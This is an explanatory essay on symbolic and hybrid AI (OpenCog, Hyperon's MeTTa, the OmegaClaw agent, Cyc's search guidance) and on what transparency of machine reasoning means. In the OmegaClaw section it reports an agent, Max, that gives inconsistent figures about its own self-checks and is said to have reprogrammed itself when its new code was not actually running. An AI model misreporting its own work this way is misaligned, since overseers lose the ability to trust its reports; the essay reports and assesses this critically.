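In OpenCog's best-known demonstrations, in 2007 and 2008, developers used a variant of the system to control virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward, explored their world and answered simple questions in English. Goertzel concedes that the virtual dogs weren't nearly as intelligent as real ones. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to a small humanoid robot called Nao, with a separate system for perception and movement. He describes the connection as "extremely simplistic", so the work didn't test tight coupling.

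Other applications used individual components. PLN and a language parser generated biological hypotheses from the abstracts of medical papers. Companies used MOSES to analyse genetic, financial and marketing data, though most of this work is unpublished. These projects suggest that the components can be useful separately, but they provide little evidence of what the components add to each other.

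The argument that the full design would reach human-level intelligence was never based on these results. *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed summary by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, describes abilities "expected to arise" in a completed system after suitable experience and education, and supports this with a "qualitative argument".

Later, developers Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a software library for neural networks. The combination worked but was inefficient, because OpenCog was much slower than the neural software. This is a serious obstacle to tight coupling, since a fast network would repeatedly be idle while the graph was processed. The slowness was one reason the developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch.

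### Hyperon and a language that can rewrite itself

The new system, Hyperon, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program consists of atoms in the Atomspace, alongside the knowledge it works on. Here is a simplified version of the bicycle example, modelled on one that Goertzel and colleagues give about frogs:

```
(= (outdoors Bike1) True)
(= (uncovered Bike1) True)
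(= (wet $x) (and (outdoors $x) (uncovered $x)))
```

If a user enters (wet Bike1), the interpreter looks for a stored equality that matches it. It finds the third line, replaces the variable with Bike1, looks up the two conditions and returns True. If the user asks about Bike2, for which the program has no facts, the interpreter returns the unresolved conditions rather than False. A user can also put a variable in the question, and the interpreter will return Bike1 as something wet.

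Because the rule is itself an atom, a program can search for it as it would for any other fact. MeTTa also has functions that add and remove atoms, so a program could delete the rule about wet things and store a better one with a third condition, that it is raining. In principle, a MeTTa program can replace all of its own code this way.

Cyc's reasoning modules are program code outside the knowledge base. Hyperon's designers want the rules of reasoning in the Atomspace instead, so that the system can examine and improve them. As Potapov puts it, code in Python "is not introspectable knowledge".

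MeTTa still depends on outside code. Anything beyond its basic types, from decimal numbers to entire neural networks, enters as a "grounded atom", a wrapper around something written in another language. A program can use a grounded atom but can't search inside it for a definition. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, also shows that renaming can turn a sensible definition of the next whole number into "(If (Has $money) (make $money))", which would be as confusing to a reader as G1073.

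Hyperon also has "neural spaces", which let a program send its usual pattern-matching queries to a neural network. For example, a language model might receive a query in English and return an answer that the software converts into atoms. The two sides share an interface, but they are still loosely coupled unless the query can also affect the network's activity as it runs.

Much of the 2023 paper describes plans, including a special chip for pattern matching and a version of Hyperon spread over computers around the world. Its clearest engineering result is a prototype Atomspace that held 300 million atoms across five servers. A single statement can take several atoms, so this figure isn't comparable with Cyc's 30 million assertions. The developers found the response times "encouraging" but gave no figures, and they had not yet connected the prototype to the MeTTa interpreter.

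One argument for Hyperon in 2023 was that language models struggled with the many-step reasoning behind major new theorems. That argument no longer holds, because language models have since produced such theorems. A formal reasoner may still make a language model more reliable or easier to check, but the reasoner's developers now have to show this by comparing the model's work with and without the reasoner.

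### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw is an AI agent that the Hyperon team introduced in 2026. *OmegaClaw-Core*, the project's description of its software, puts the core at about 200 lines of MeTTa. The core runs a continuous loop in which the agent sets goals, takes actions and stores memories, even when nobody is talking to it. The agent's language model comes from an outside supplier, Anthropic by default.

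According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, documentation from the AI company Fetch.ai, OmegaClaw has a working memory, a long-term memory and an Atomspace. It can pass problems to two formal engines, one for PLN and one for Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic. The language model orchestrates both, so a subsymbolic process controls when the agent uses logic. In 2023 Potapov favoured the opposite arrangement, in which explicit knowledge and reasoning would control neural networks as specialised modules.

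The language model can act on what the logic concludes, so each influences the other, but the coupling is still loose. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an early OmegaClaw agent called Max as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. The parts still missing include sophisticated inference control and trained connections between the language model's internal activity and the Atomspace. Such connections would be a step towards tight coupling.

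Goertzel's main evidence for the agent's abilities is a conversation about honesty. He gave Max a mathematical paper, written with the help of language models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent system. Max objected that an agent can't correct dishonesty it can't detect, and cited an earlier check of seven of its beliefs about itself. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem to address the problem. The objection was good, but a language model might have raised it without any symbolic layer.

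The details are also unreliable. Max first reported that five of the seven beliefs were inflated and that only a colleague's challenge had exposed them. It later said that the colleague had caught two of the seven. According to the essay's subtitle, the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but when Goertzel asked a few days later, Max replied that it had written code for the new checks but that the code was not yet running in its main loop.

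A draft called *Architectural Comparison* proposes a better test. It appears to be the work of the agent itself, under the name MeTTaClaw, and it describes four versions to compare:

| Version | Continuous loop and lasting memory | Logic tools |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

All four would use the same language model, and judges would score the results without knowing which version produced them. Comparing A with B would show what the logic adds, which talking with Max cannot show.

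The draft includes a few observations from version A. When the agent faced logical uncertainty, it used its symbolic tools without prompting in 23% of cycles. It also repeatedly confused two names. In early cycles it never corrected this mistake unaided, but after cycle 850 it did so 67% of the time. The draft attributes the improvement to the loop, not the logic, but these figures come from a single agent observing itself with both the loop and the tools available, so they don't show which one caused the improvement. The plan is to run each version for at least 500 cycles, but neither that comparison nor any outside evaluation of OmegaClaw appears to have been published.

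## Can a fully explicit system become generally intelligent with feasible computation?

The main argument against a fully explicit route to general intelligence is about cost. It accepts that a machine with unlimited time could draw any conclusion its statements support, but denies that a real machine could do so quickly enough to be useful. The argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence needs a language with quantifiers, beliefs about beliefs, and defaults.
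2. No procedure for reasoning in such a language is efficient in every case.
3. Hand-made heuristics can't control the search in a large knowledge base.
4. People can't write down enough knowledge, especially about how things look and how to do things.

These premises don't prove the conclusion. The mathematical results about efficiency are solid, but they limit neural and hybrid systems too. The limits of handwritten heuristics and knowledge have been obstacles for Cyc. Machine learning can ease both limits, but it makes it less clear that the system is still fully explicit.

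### Why the language has to be expressive

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy general AI has to be able to represent more or less anything people say to each other. One of their examples is a president who wants a rival country to worry about what a third country will do. This doesn't fit naturally in a table of facts, because the rival's worry is part of what the president wants.

Much more ordinary knowledge can also be hard to reason with. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, point out that the power of first-order logic lies largely in what it allows people to leave unsaid. A logician can write that Sue's parent is Bill or George without specifying which, or that Bill has at least one male cousin without naming him. A standard database can list only definite facts, but this makes it fast. A program can find out how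 many courses a department offers by counting rows. If the system knows only that at least one of two further courses belongs to the department, counting no longer works and the program has to reason about the possibilities. A machine that learns about the world piece by piece will always have incomplete knowledge of this kind.

Some designers restricted their languages anyway, to keep reasoning fast. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil, who had worked with one of these languages, reported in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991) that it couldn't express many important concepts. Users had to invent their own mechanisms for these, which could bring back the slow reasoning that the restriction was meant to prevent.

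So a general system probably needs an expressive language, but it doesn't need to use the full language for every inference. Levesque and Brachman suggest that people don't either. Someone reading a geography book seems to be able to handle only very few "either … or" statements, and has to switch to a special puzzle-solving mode to handle more.

### What the complexity results prove

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but otherwise it may run forever. While the search is running, the user can't tell whether it will eventually find a proof.

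Default rules make this worse. The rule that a bicycle left in the rain gets wet applies only if the engine finds no exception, such as a cover. But there is no general way to confirm that a proof of an exception doesn't exist. Levesque and Brachman call this paradoxical, since people seem to use defaults to save effort.

Removing the quantifiers makes the problem solvable but still hard. Propositional logic has only whole statements, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". The satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes a formula true. With n basic statements there are 2ⁿ assignments, which is about a billion for 30 statements and about 10³⁰ for 100. Satisfiability is NP-complete. This means a solution is quick to check, and an efficient method for finding one would give an efficient method for every other problem whose solutions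 are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Deduction is hard too, because a conclusion follows from its premises exactly when the premises and the conclusion's negation can't all be true.

A program given 30 facts of the form "this equation or that one holds" may have to solve about a billion systems of equations, because each fact doubles the number of possible cases (Brachman and Levesque, 2005, lecture slides).

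A very small change to a language can make reasoning in it intractable. Levesque and Brachman compared two simple languages for describing kinds of things. The smaller one can express "a person who has a friend" and "a person whose children are all happy", and can join descriptions with "and". A program can check whether one of these descriptions covers another in time proportional to the square of their length. The larger language adds a single operator, which narrows a relation, so that "friend" can become "male friend". This addition makes the same check intractable, even though the language has no "or" or "not".

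An example shows why. Suppose that Ann meets two descriptions in the larger language:

- All her children who have a male friend are happy.
- All her children whose male friends are all doctors are happy.

It follows that all Ann's children are happy, but a program has to consider two cases to infer this. A child with a male friend is happy because of the first description. A child with no male friends has no male friend who isn't a doctor, so the second description applies. The new operator introduces an implicit "or", and with many such operators the cases can multiply as they do in satisfiability. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, call the computation needed for inference "perilously sensitive" to changes of this kind.

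As Levesque and Brachman note, writing the knowledge in English wouldn't help, because the questions are hard to answer in any notation. Using a neural network wouldn't help either. A network that always answered such questions correctly, in time that grew only modestly with their length, would be the efficient method that nobody has found. The complexity results therefore rule out a perfect reasoner of any design and give no reason to prefer one design over another.

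### How much worst cases matter

A complexity result of this kind describes the hardest questions, which a system may rarely meet. Levesque and Brachman accepted this but still thought worst cases mattered. A mathematician with an open problem might be willing to wait months for a theorem prover, but a robot that has to work out whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, can't wait that long. Levesque and Brachman also objected that nobody could say what an average question was like. A program can stop at a time limit and answer "unknown", which is better than a wrong answer, but then its users can't predict from the logic alone what it will be able to conclude.

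Doyle and Patil replied that worst-case time is the wrong way to judge a reasoner, because any guaranteed speed will be too slow for some task and the value of an answer depends on its use. They wanted systems with fully expressive languages that would tolerate incomplete answers and weigh the resources each inference uses against its benefit.

Later experience mostly supports them. Modern satisfiability solvers learn a new constraint from each dead end, and engineers routinely use them on industrial problems with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in general, even for very small networks, but developers train enormous ones well enough to be useful.

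People don't work out everything that follows from what they know either. The rules of chess are enough to determine perfect play, but nobody who knows them can work it out. General intelligence therefore can't require a machine to find every consequence of its knowledge, and Cyc's designers gave up that goal long ago. The practical question is whether a machine can find the useful conclusions among a vast number of useless ones.

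### Ten steps of search

Suppose that 20 rules apply at each step of a 10-step argument. There are then 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible paths. A program that tries a million paths a second would need about 119 days to try them all. If good guidance leaves only 3 rules worth trying at each step, there are 59,049 paths, and the search takes less than a tenth of a second.

Twenty rules per step is too low for Cyc. *Identifying Useful Inference Paths in Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases by Retrograde Analysis* (Sharma and Goolsbey, 2017) reports that hundreds of rules generally apply at each point in a search. With 200 rules per step, the same 10-step search would take more than three billion years. More than 2,000 rules are relevant to questions about what kind of thing something is, so two such steps alone can involve over 4 million paths.

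Long arguments need even better guidance. With 3 rules to try at each step, one of Cyc's hundred-step arguments would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths. To finish in a minute and a half, the program would have to try an average of only about 1.2 rules per step, so it would have to choose the right rule almost every time. Many long arguments can be broken into parts, which makes the search much smaller. Ten separate 10-step arguments, with 3 rules per step, give only about 590,000 paths in total. So a program that can guess useful intermediate results may gain more than one that is only good at choosing rules.

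Cyc's roughly 1,100 specialised modules shorten the search by removing steps. If modules can look up the results of 4 of the 10 steps in the original example, the other 6 leave 64 million paths, which take about a minute to search. But the team has written these modules by hand, averaging roughly 30 a year since 1989, and a generally intelligent machine would keep encountering kinds of problems that no programmer had prepared it for. Lenat and Marcus write that, in the field generally, "achieving adequate speed for highly expressive languages remains an unsolved problem".

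### Teaching Cyc where to look

Cyc's engine scores the possible inference steps with a set of heuristics and takes the step with the highest total. People can write these heuristics, or a program can learn them from earlier searches. Cycorp's researchers tested three ways of learning them.

*Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) addresses the time Cyc wasted on absurd ideas. When asked what events make up a birthday party, the engine would try a rule about the absorption of photons, because both concern events that are parts of other events. The researchers collected cases in which each rule had worked and had a program learn what those cases had in common. For example, one rule about location had worked for the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and a stadium in Anaheim, so the engine learned to postpone it when the question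 was about a cell in a leaf. The resulting 18,383 decision trees are short lists of conditions that a person can read. The researchers also used 2.5 million examples from past searches to fit a formula that predicts how many answers a line of inquiry will yield.

The 2017 study borrowed a technique from chess programs, which solve endgames by working backwards from the final position. The program first found rules that could complete a proof using stored facts alone. It then added earlier rules one at a time and kept the sequences that led to an answer. This produced about 72,000 useful sequences of up to four rules, which the engine then favoured in its searches.

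The third study, *Simulation-Based Approach to Efficient Commonsense Reasoning in Very Large Knowledge Bases* (Sharma and Goolsbey, 2019), used Monte Carlo tree search, which had been very successful in Go programs. The engine ran hundreds of thousands of simulated searches, recorded which choices led to answers, and preferred similar choices later. The baseline engine already used the guidance learned in the two earlier studies.

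| Learned guidance | Questions | Answered before | Answered after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and prediction formula (2016) | 307 on military subjects | 48% | 99% | 16.6 |
| | 1,705 on biology | 64% | 96% | 13.5 |
| | 1,736 others, including common sense | 26% | 92% | 14.7 |
| Successful rule sequences (2017) | 600 needing up to half a minute | 97% | 98% | 2.1 |
| | 309 needing half a minute to 10 minutes | 60% | 91% | 7.1 |
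| | 225 needing 10 to 40 minutes | 23% | 80% | 5.6 |
| | 277 needing 40 to 60 minutes, in two sets | 8% and 20% | 97% and 97% | 21.5 and 19.1 |
| Simulated searches (2019) | 1,022 in four sets | 46% to 82% | 92% to 94% | 3.3 to 7.1 |

In an unguided search with 20 rules per step, a 20-fold speed-up would allow just one more step in the same time. Guidance that removes bad choices at every step helps more, because its benefit grows with the length of the search. The results broadly fit this pattern. In 2017 the gains were smallest on the easiest questions and largest on the hardest. In 2019 the 597 questions that had taken less than 100 seconds were answered only 1.23 times faster.

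The tests have limits. Cycorp's engineers and programmers wrote the questions, often for projects that used Cyc, so the knowledge base probably contained what was needed to answer most of them. The percentages count the questions the engine answered, and the papers don't separately report how many answers were right. The 2019 figures also come from the best settings in each test. Even with the new guidance, the engine spent an average of about two minutes on each question in the harder set of 140 from 2017, running on a four-core computer, which is much too slow for conversation.

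Still, these are large gains on ordinary hardware, and they show that Cyc's earlier heuristics were far from the best possible. The premise about hand-made heuristics looks right, but it doesn't rule out a system that keeps its knowledge in logical statements and learns how to search them.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

By combining general rules, a system can derive far more facts than people entered. Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could draw tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning. For example, Cyc can immediately infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, though nobody entered that fact.

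When Cycorp put larger teams on the writing, total productivity generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer. This is evidence against the idea that Cyc just needed a bigger budget.

Perceptual knowledge is harder still. Doyle and Patil explain that "cat" is a primitive concept in the systems they studied, meaning it isn't defined in terms of other concepts. A system that classifies things by definition can't recognise a cat even from an exact description, unless the description includes the fact that it is a cat. Practical skills have a similar problem. An ontologist can write that a can opener opens cans, but probably can't describe how the handle feels when the blade has slipped.

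In principle, a programmer could get round this by writing out a trained neural network in logic. One statement might record that the connection from unit 512 to unit 87 has a weight of 0.37, and a general rule would describe how each unit adds up its inputs. The inference engine could then derive from the pixels of a photograph that the photograph shows a cat.

This shows that logic can express the computation, but it does little to support the fully explicit approach. The knowledge would still come from training, not from people writing it down. Running the network as logic would also be very slow. A network with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications to process one input. An engine that performs a million inferences a second would take about 17 minutes to do them, while a graphics chip takes a small fraction of a second.

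More importantly, the statements would be about the network, not about cats. Levesque and Brachman illustrate the difference with two short programs that give the same answers about colours. One stores the fact that snow is white and has a general rule for printing colours. The other has an instruction to print "It's white" when someone asks about snow. A person can read both programs, but only the first contains a statement about snow. Like the printing instruction, the statement about units 512 and 87 describes what a program does without expressing anything about the world.

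### Letting a language model write the statements

By the end of his life, Lenat had stopped defending a purely logical approach. In 2023 he and Marcus concluded that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine language models with formal reasoning. Cycorp had already told customers in 2021 that the best answer to "Machine Learning or Cyc?" was often "Both". Wolfram regards Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic.

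Lenat and Marcus described several ways to join Cyc and a language model. In some, Cyc could help the model by challenging its false claims, finding reasoning to support its true ones, or generating millions or billions of common-sense statements to train it on. Many of these would be things people rarely write down, such as that everyone believes cats can breathe.

The language model could also help Cyc, which matters more for the feasibility argument. The model would translate ordinary text into draft CycL. Cyc would repair each draft as far as it could, then check whether it could already prove or disprove the result. To improve the drafts, Cyc would use its existing templates to turn its stored statements into English and have the model translate them back. Since Cyc has the original statements, it can correct the model's translations without a person's help. The knowledge base could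 supply tens of millions of such exercises.

If this worked, the main difficulty would be checking knowledge rather than writing it. Lenat guessed that a typical person knows 100 million things. Checking that many statements at one minute each would take one person more than 800 working years. If nobody checked them and 1% were wrong, the knowledge base would contain a million errors. Cyc could detect those that contradicted its existing statements, but the purpose is to add knowledge it lacks, so it may have nothing to compare a new statement with.

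The paper reports only the flawed GPT-3 translation and does not test the whole process. No one appears to have published such a test with Cyc since, but language models have become much better at writing formal languages. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified a 17-million-line proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can tell from the form of the statement "wet metal may rust" whether it is true.

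Another proposal is for an AI system to write a readable world model, such as a program that predicts what will happen if someone leaves a bicycle in the rain. Some AI safety researchers hope to use such models to check a machine's plans before it acts. Levesque and Brachman's analysis helps explain the appeal. A map has one mark for each town, so its user can read off an answer without reasoning through cases. But a map can't show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which one. An equally definite world model would need a separate run for each possibility, and 30 independent uncertainties would again give about a billion cases, so in practice the user would have to run a sample of them. Engineers already use readable models for limited systems such as aircraft and power grids, but as of December 2026 a readable model of everyday life remains a research goal.

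### Hybrids have hard problems too

A hybrid system that uses probabilities still faces all of these difficulties. Exact inference in a Bayesian network is at least as hard as satisfiability. To see why, suppose a network has a node for each basic statement in a formula, made true or false by its own coin toss, and one more node that is true when the whole formula is true. The probability that this last node is true is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a program that could always calculate that probability quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly.

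PLN avoids exact inference by applying a simple formula to a few statements at a time, though the results may be incoherent. It still has to choose which statements to combine. A store of a million statements has about 500 billion pairs, and trying each one once would take almost six days at a million pairs a second. PLN also has a less clear stopping point than an ordinary theorem prover. One valid proof settles a question in classical logic, but in PLN another argument may always change the truth value.

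OpenCog's attention mechanism is meant to deal with this. If 100 statements are in the attentional focus, there are only 4,950 pairs to consider. But an inference will fail if it needs a statement outside the focus. Attention is thus another heuristic for controlling search, and OpenCog's record doesn't yet show that it works better than the guidance Cyc has learned.

In other hybrids, the logical side can take up much of the running time. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) timed six systems that combine neural networks with logical or probabilistic reasoning, and found that the reasoning took between 34.8% and 63.9% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, Google's system for olympiad geometry problems, it took 63.8% of the time but accounted for only 19.3% of the arithmetic operations. Graphics chips are much better at multiplying large tables of numbers than at following branching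 chains of logic. In the paper's measurements, matrix multiplication used 96.8% of the chip's computing throughput, while logic used 14.7%.

Wan and colleagues designed a co-processor that runs this kind of reasoning 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and edge graphics chips. That speed would make many hybrids more practical, particularly in robots. But Wan and colleagues also found that logical reasoning scales poorly, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and faster hardware doesn't change that. On the reasoning tests they compared, hybrids were generally more accurate than language models of similar size.

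Developers of hybrids have also argued that their rivals' designs are infeasible. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (September 2023), Goertzel argued that incremental improvements to language models could not produce human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computation, though such models could be important parts of a hybrid. He described them as limited to the kinds of tasks found on the internet. Language models have since solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions were not on the internet, so that limit was at least much less strict than he suggested. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims that a whole approach needs too much computation, though it doesn't prove that language models alone will reach human-level AGI.

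### What remains explicit

If a language model writes a knowledge base and engineers then switch the model off, the remaining system can still be fully explicit, because all the knowledge it uses is in readable statements. The complexity results do not rule out such a system becoming generally intelligent. But it would need another source of perceptual knowledge, and the obvious one is a neural network. If that network keeps running, and it and the logic influence each other, the system is a hybrid.

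Systems with learned search control are harder to classify. The decision trees Cycorp's researchers produced in 2016 are readable, so an engine guided by them could still count as fully explicit. The 2019 method is harder to follow because it uses 2,698 features to compare each situation with similar ones from past simulations. If a neural network guided the search, the knowledge base would stay explicit, but the reasons for trying one rule before another would not.

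In classical logic, a bad guide affects only the engine's speed and which conclusions it finds. It can make the engine miss a proof, but can't make an invalid proof valid. Cyc uses default reasoning, so a bad guide can also change its answer. In the earlier example of the aluminium bicycle, the engine had one argument that the bicycle would rust and a more specific argument that it wouldn't. If the guide sends the engine to the first argument and time runs out before it finds the second, Cyc will answer that the bicycle will rust, and a person who checks every step of that argument will find no mistake.

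## What it means for machine thought to be transparent

A person can follow every step of Cyc's mistaken argument about the aluminium bicycle and still not see why the engine failed to find the better one. Whether that makes Cyc transparent depends on what the word means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that machine learning researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things. He concluded that anyone who calls a system interpretable should first define the term. At least five properties are called transparency, and a system can have some of them without the others.

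### Five kinds of transparency

The most familiar meaning of transparency is that a person can read what the system has stored. Cyc's statement that dogs have four legs is readable, and so is Lipton's example from a decision tree (a flowchart of questions), where one box covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The weights of a large trained network are not readable, and access to them alone doesn't help. MIRI's 2013 survey points out that if engineers copied a human brain into a computer, they could look up any value in it, but it would still be mostly a black box. Even a readable number can mislead. Lipton notes that a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

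Being able to trace the steps to a conclusion is different from being able to read what the conclusion says. An engine that derives G1073(bicycle) can record exactly the same steps as one that derives Wet(bicycle), though only the second conclusion is readable. A PLN statement with a shortened trail may be perfectly clear even though part of its history is gone. A program can also log every multiplication in a neural network, but none of those steps is a reason that anyone could agree or disagree with.

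A trace can also be false or incomplete. For the three-weight unit that responds to rain, the trace is the whole computation. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and a second model learned to produce explanations like those of human players. These explanations might sound plausible without describing why the first model acted. Cyc's engine did use the steps in its argument about the bicycle, but the trace leaves out why it searched there. One way to check a trace is to change a factor it lists. Suppose a bank's program lists low income as its only reason for refusing a loan. If the applicant's income doubles and the program still refuses, the list was incomplete.

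Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. A variable called Raining is well grounded if a working rain gauge sets it. Lipton gives a medical case where grounding failed subtly. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. The records supported this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a doctor would naturally take "low risk" to mean that a patient needed less care. A hospital that used the model to decide who to treat first would withdraw the treatment that had kept the risk low.

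Finally, transparency depends on whether a person can grasp the whole system in the time available. Most people can hold three weights and a threshold in mind. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints, so a person could follow any single decision in a minute but could not realistically work through the whole tree. Lipton separates the size of the whole model from the number of steps in one decision, and argues that long rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network because human capacity is so limited. The time available also varies with the job, since an accident investigator may have months to study an autopilot and a pilot has only seconds.

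### Explanations after the fact

Lipton's main distinction is between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a decision without necessarily revealing how the model reached it. To explain a decision post hoc, a program might write a justification in English, highlight the parts of an image that most affected the answer, or show a doctor the past tumours that the model treats as most similar to the new one.

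People mostly explain their decisions after the fact. As Lipton observes, the process that produces a person's decision may be quite separate from the one that produces their explanation, and nobody can inspect either very well. Engineers can add post-hoc explanations to an opaque model without making it less accurate. A doctor, for example, may find it helpful to see similar tumours even without knowing how the model works.

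A plausible explanation can still be wrong. The highlighting on an image applies only to that exact image, and changing one pixel may produce very different highlighting. Lipton is more worried about developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have cited applicants' "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions, often concealing racial or gender discrimination.

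A person can't tell from the wording alone which kind of explanation they are reading. "The bicycle will rust because it is wet metal" might be a translation of the inference steps, or it might come from a language model asked to justify the answer.

### The common view and Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the 2013 survey to set out a common view and then question it. On that view, outside testing gives some confidence in a system, but a transparent design allows further checks, and logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones. He quotes Galliers, among others, who argued in 1988 that anyone can examine a theory written as logical axioms for inconsistencies, whereas important properties of an ordinary program may be implicit in the code as a whole.

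Logical methods can also make formal verification easier. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification, and engineers have done it for parts of flight controls, railway controls and pacemakers. The proof is only as good as the specification, which covers only the hazards its author thought of. Verification is also slow. Engineers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of CICS, a software project often cited as a major success for these methods.

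Muehlhauser suggests that if the common view is right, people who want safe AI should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods easier to inspect. The view still has defenders. In a report, Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI the most promising path for applications that need structured knowledge and explainability.

Muehlhauser thought that 200 rules might well be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he was much less sure about 100,000 of each. Each rule in the larger set may be just as readable, but 100,000 rules form about 5 billion pairs, any of which might interact, and nobody can keep track of them all.

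He also asked whether the categories predict transparency at all, since engineers can express a probabilistic model of the world in either logic or a Bayesian network. The claim that 90% of wet steel rusts could be a PLN statement or an entry in a network's table, and a reader would learn the same thing from both. A neural network written out in logic counts as logic-based, but a reader would learn nothing about cats from it. Knowing a system's category therefore reveals little about its transparency until someone has looked at what its statements are about.

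 The category says little, then, until someone has looked at what the statements are about.

Muehlhauser's last doubt was that some of what people call transparency may belong to the interface and not to the system behind it. He mentions Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the US warship Vincennes shot down in 1988, partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. A better interface can help people find and understand what a system contains, but it can't supply a missing step in a trace or connect a symbol to the right thing in the world.

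A large Bayesian network has the advantage that a user can look up its estimate on a topic, but only if the user knows which node stands for that topic.

### The label argument

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses that gap in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts with a small network of the kind Judea Pearl uses to teach causal reasoning. In this network, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which makes it slippery.

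This example uses invented numbers to show what the network can do. Suppose that winter and summer are equally likely, and that the pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on.

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the sprinkler is on | 10% | 50% |

Overall, it rains 35% of the time and the pavement is wet 59.5% of the time, so if the pavement is wet, the chance of rain is 0.35/0.595, or about 59%. If a neighbour then mentions that the sprinkler is on, the chance of rain falls to 18%, because the sprinkler accounts for the water and makes summer more likely.

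The five labels can be replaced with random strings, so that season becomes q7f, sprinkler m2x, rain d9k, wet z4p and slippery h8c. If z4p is true, d9k has a probability of 59%, and if m2x is also true, this falls to 18%. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody could tell that it is about water. Wentworth points out that the same structure could describe sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day.

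The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A model's behaviour does not depend on its labels.
2. To interpret a model is to work out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. Labels therefore can't do this work, because a model with the wrong labels would behave in the same way.
4. Without the labels, people are no better at finding these correspondences in a logical or probabilistic model than in a neural network.

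Wentworth concludes that deep learning is no less interpretable than the alternatives. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees has learned what it represents. To learn as much about a node labelled "tree", the researcher would have to ignore the label and show that the node tracks trees, which is basically the same job. Wentworth even suggests it may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because when nodes are unlabelled, people at least know they don't understand the system.

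The first premise is true of the sprinkler network and of an ordinary inference engine. It is false for an agent whose language model takes the stored statements as input, because "rain" and "d9k" would affect the model's output differently. But this doesn't make the labels reliable, since a bad label can cause errors in the model's output as well as mislead human readers.

The second premise is more doubtful because it treats grounding as all there is to interpretability. Other kinds of transparency remain when the labels are removed. For example, a reader can still see that q7f affects h8c only through the other variables. If d9k is wired to a rain gauge and h8c to a warning light, an overseer can trace how the gauge's reading affects the light without names for the variables in between.

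### How much labels and size matter

The most useful objection was to the fourth premise. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay compared two systems that do the same job, a probabilistic program with M unlabelled parameters and a deep network with N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, probably nobody can interpret either. The network is a thousand times larger in both cases, so what matters is whether the program is small enough for a person to understand. The reviewer thought the essay's point was true and important but its title was too strong, and would have preferred a title saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable messes too.

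The sprinkler network is small enough that a person could work out what its nodes mean if the labels were removed. There are 120 ways to assign the five labels to the five nodes, and anyone who knows how sprinklers and rain work can rule out all but two from the arrows alone. Those two differ only in which node is the sprinkler and which is the rain, and watching the network's values on one rainy afternoon with the sprinkler off would show which is correct. For a network with a billion nodes, nobody would even have a list of labels to start from.

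Another commenter doubted that M would usually be much smaller than N, arguing that flexible probabilistic programs generally need about as many parameters as deep networks. They can use far fewer only when the modeller already understands the process well, as in some physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to support more than a simple model.

Labels that people write are also evidence of meaning, even though the program ignores them. The programmer who named a variable "Season" normally also wrote the code that sets it, perhaps by looking up the date in a calendar. Even where the label is unreliable, a reader can test the code against it and notice, for instance, that the code will give the wrong season in Melbourne.

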